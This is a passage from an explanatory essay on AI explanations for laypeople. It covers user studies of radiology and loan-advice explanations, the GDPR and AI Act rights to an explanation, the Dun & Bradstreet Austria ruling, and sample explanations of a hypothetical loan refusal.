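Genc, Ahsen and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension of radiology reports*, tested whether explanations help laypeople judge if a sentence from a report describes something normal or abnormal. Each participant read one sentence, such as "No evidence of erosion in the incus and malleus" (two bones of the ear). The 4,302 participants were workers on an online marketplace in 2019, not patients, and about one in six worked in health care.

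Some participants had no help and some saw a model's prediction. Others also saw the words behind the prediction, for instance that the model associated "normal" and "clear" with a normal diagnosis. At least three people judged each sentence under each condition, and the researchers counted the majority's answer. Overall, explanations raised the odds of a correct answer by about half. The gain was largest on sentences that the unaided majority had got wrong:

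| Model's prediction | Correct with prediction only | Correct with prediction and words |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 76.4% | 88.9% |
| Wrong | 25% | 50% |

The second row is surprising because explaining a wrong prediction might have made it more convincing. Genc and colleagues mention explanations that listed words such as "left" and "canal" as signs of disease. Readers can doubt this without medical training, and they could check the evidence in seconds because it was in the sentence itself.

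Genc and colleagues conclude that explanations help people correct their own first impressions, but the study compared different people, and no participant gave a first impression and then revised it. The table is based on only 184 majority answers, and with two options, 50% is no better than guessing. Genc and colleagues also claim in the abstract that explanations helped more when the model was confident, but in the regression results, explanations doubled the odds of a correct answer when confidence was low and made almost no difference when it was high.

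### Explanations in conversation

A fixed explanation can't adapt to the question a person has in mind, and Miller made the same complaint about lists of causes. A *conversational explanation* lets the person ask questions. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 306 people, most of whom had no background in machine learning. For each of ten loan applications, they made a decision, saw a model's advice and then decided again. The advice was right 70% of the time.

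One group saw only the advice. The other four could consult the same five kinds of explanation, including SHAP scores, a counterfactual and a tool for changing the application and rerunning the model. They used a dashboard, a scripted chatbot, a scripted chatbot that also brought up the features they had relied on themselves, or a chatbot run by GPT-4:

| | Advice only | Dashboard | Scripted chatbot | Chatbot that raised the user's own reasons | GPT-4 chatbot |
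|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |
| Agreement with the advice | 74% | 86% | 89% | 85% | 89% |
| Wrong first answer changed to right advice | 35% | 50% | 60% | 52% | 48% |
| Right first answer kept against wrong advice | 57% | 29% | 23% | 26% | 11% |
| Average time | 22 min | 34 min | 52 min | 45 min | 62 min |

All four kinds of explanation made people agree with the model more, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Someone who accepted every piece of advice would have been more accurate than the average for any of the five groups. People who talked to GPT-4 spent almost three times as long as those who saw only the advice, and they abandoned nearly all of their correct answers that conflicted with the model's advice.

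According to the paper's abstract, conversation gave users a better understanding than the dashboard did. But the paper's test of that hypothesis found no significant difference between the dashboard and the scripted chatbots, and the GPT-4 group did significantly worse than all three on the objective measure. That measure compares the three features that mattered most to each person's decision with the features that SHAP ranked highest for the model, so someone who understood the model but disagreed with it would score badly. However, people who accepted 89% of the advice probably didn't disagree with the model often.

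### Requests, ratings and understanding

It is hard to learn what people want explained by asking them. Users tend to accept a particular explanation when researchers offer it, because accepting seems to have no downside. If researchers ask an open question, users have to imagine what they might have wanted. Deters, Reinhardt and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce both problems in *Identifying Explanation Needs* by asking 66 people about software they had recently used.

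Participants reported 99 occasions when they needed to know how to do something with the software and 35 when they needed to know why it had behaved as it did. Another 15 concerned the subject matter, 11 privacy or security, and 3 screen layout. They were recalling their use of everyday software, so the proportions may be very different for a loan decision. For a refused applicant, the equivalent of a how-to question might be "How do I appeal?"

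Developers could also design software to detect signs that someone needs help, such as moving back and forth between screens. Participants described some detectable behaviour for more than 80% of the needs about using the software, but for only one of the 11 about privacy or security. A program that offered help only after detecting such signs would therefore miss many people worried about their data.

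In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) reviewed 37 studies and concluded that people new to a subject want a conversational system to explain its findings and also the subject's concepts, while experts want brief answers. They cite only one study for the novices' preference. They also found that many studies did no testing with the people who would use the system.

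Even a strong preference for an explanation doesn't show that anyone learned from it. *MetaExplainer* (Chari, Seneviratne and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that answers questions about a diabetes model in plain language. More than 90% of the 20 people who tried it said it helped them trust the AI and satisfied their curiosity. But its answers scored only 25% for faithfulness to the results they were supposed to summarise. The participants were students and researchers who worked with AI, so laypeople would presumably have found the unfaithful answers no easier to spot.

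To test understanding, researchers could show Ana an explanation and then ask whether the model would approve her if her debt were $8,000. If she can't tell, she hasn't learned how to change the outcome, even if she liked the explanation.

### The right to an explanation under the GDPR

In the EU, some people have a legal right to an explanation. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An automatic refusal of online credit is one of the regulation's own examples. The right does not apply if a contract requires such a decision, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Where an organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person reach a human, give their point of view and contest the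 decision.

Article 15(1)(h) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people subject to automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers long disagreed about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation, since the regulation mentions such a right only in its preamble. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that it does.

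The case began when a mobile phone company refused a woman, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain data about her equal weight, and sent her a score that suggested very good credit. An Austrian court found this insufficient, and another asked the Court of Justice what Dun & Bradstreet had to provide.

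The Court answered that CK must get a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. She must be able to understand which of her personal data the company used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because most people couldn't understand them. The complexity of a model doesn't excuse a company from explaining it. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

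The words "actually applied" matter as much as the demand for simplicity because, on a natural reading, they rule out explanations that sound plausible but give reasons the model didn't use. A company that gives people a surrogate's reasons would therefore need evidence that they match the original model's.

People also have a right under Article 15 to see their data and check its accuracy. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. An Austrian rule generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the Court held that EU law doesn't allow this.

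The word "solely" limits these rights. If an analyst at the lender seriously reviews each application, Article 22 may not apply. But the lender can't avoid Article 22 just by buying a score from someone else. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the Court ruled in 2023 that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to offer a contract.

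### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people the right to ask for an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, even if the decision isn't fully automated. The decision must significantly affect the person in a way that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The high-risk uses listed in Annex III include assessing people's creditworthiness.

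| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Solely automated, with legal or similarly significant effects | Made on the basis of a listed high-risk system's output, with similar effects |
| Who must explain | The organisation that controls the data processing | The organisation that uses the system |
| What it must explain | The procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data | The system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements |
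| In force in December 2026 | Yes | Formally, but probably without effect until 2 December 2027 |

The Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, as Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* (2026) notes. Shortly before that date, an amending law (Council of the European Union, 2026) postponed them, to 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III. Article 86 isn't among the postponed provisions, but the rules that classify a system as high-risk are. The most natural reading is that nobody can use the right in Article 86 until those rules apply, although the amending law doesn't address the point and a court could disagree.

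The Act will cover a high-risk system that was already in use before that date only if its design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030, but a private lender that introduced its network in 2026 and didn't change its design might never owe Ana an explanation under Article 86. It could still owe her one under the GDPR, and Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right.

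Neither article helps a lay user who merely asks an app about a scan, because nobody has made a decision about them.

### Two explanations of Ana's refusal

Suppose Ana's lender operates in the EU (the currency doesn't matter) and its computer refuses her using the original formula. An analyst who reviews the case could use a note like this, in which the repayment rates are invented:

> The applicant scored 15, below the threshold of 20. Income added 45 points, debts subtracted 20, and one late payment subtracted 10. A credit bureau supplied the late payment and matched it to the applicant by name only. Of past borrowers with similar scores, 85% repaid, and we need 90% to break even.

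Ana could use a letter like this:

> Our computer system refused your application. It used your income ($45,000), your debts ($10,000) and one late payment. A higher income raises the score, while debts and late payments lower it. If everything else had stayed the same, the system would have approved you with no late payment, with debts of $7,500 or less, or with an income of $50,000 or more. If any of these facts is wrong, or we have overlooked something, you can ask a member of staff to review the decision.

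The analyst's note contains two reasons to look again: the weak match and the fact that most similar borrowers repaid. But it doesn't include Ana's account. She may know that she has never paid late, or that she paid late once while she was in hospital.

The letter tells her what the system used and what would have changed the result, so it would probably satisfy the Court. It leaves out where the record of the late payment came from, which is what she most needs to know if the record is wrong. The lender could add this in one sentence. The letter also doesn't tell her how reliable the score is, whether paying off debt would make her more likely to repay, or whether the lender will use the same formula next year.

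The formula is short enough that the lender could print the calculation too. If the lender used the network that penalised applications made after midnight, the letter would also have to mention the time of her application.

### Convincing letters and ways to object

A simple explanation may persuade people without informing them. In the experiment by He and colleagues, explanations made lay users accept more wrong advice. Someone in Ana's position might find the letter reasonable and therefore not appeal. CK received a short, easily understood explanation, but according to the Vienna court there were clear signs that it was false. She could hardly have discovered this from the explanation alone, but she noticed that a good score didn't fit with a refusal.

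One reply is to give people ways to test or appeal a decision, so that they don't have to take the explanation on trust. The lender could put its model online and let Ana change her details and see the result. In the loan experiment, the four groups with explanations had such a tool and still relied on the model too much. But they were trying to judge whether an application deserved a loan, and rerunning a model shows only what the model would predict. Ana wants to know what the model would predict, so the tool could work well for her.

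A lender might object that applicants would learn to game the model. Because the formula is so simple, a tool that displayed scores would reveal all the weights after a few tries. The lender could show only "approve" or "refuse" and limit the number of attempts, but determined applicants could still learn a lot by comparing results.

Testing the model won't correct a false record or show whether late payments *should* count. For that, Ana needs an appeal where she can present facts the model never had. A reviewer who reads only the model's reasons may be persuaded by them, so the reviewer should also see Ana's evidence and have the authority to reverse the refusal.

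Appeals can also be very slow. CK won her case in Austria in October 2019 and was still trying to enforce her right to an explanation when the Court of Justice ruled in February 2025. Few people would persist that long over a phone contract. Individual appeals are also a poor way to find out whether a lender treats whole groups unfairly, because each applicant sees only one decision and a regulator would have to compare many decisions to find out.

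Researchers could test whether a letter informs people by having volunteers apply for simulated loans and putting mistakes in some of their records. If the letter is informative, more of the volunteers with mistakes should appeal, without many pointless appeals from the rest. If it merely persuades people to accept the decision, appeals would fall in both groups.
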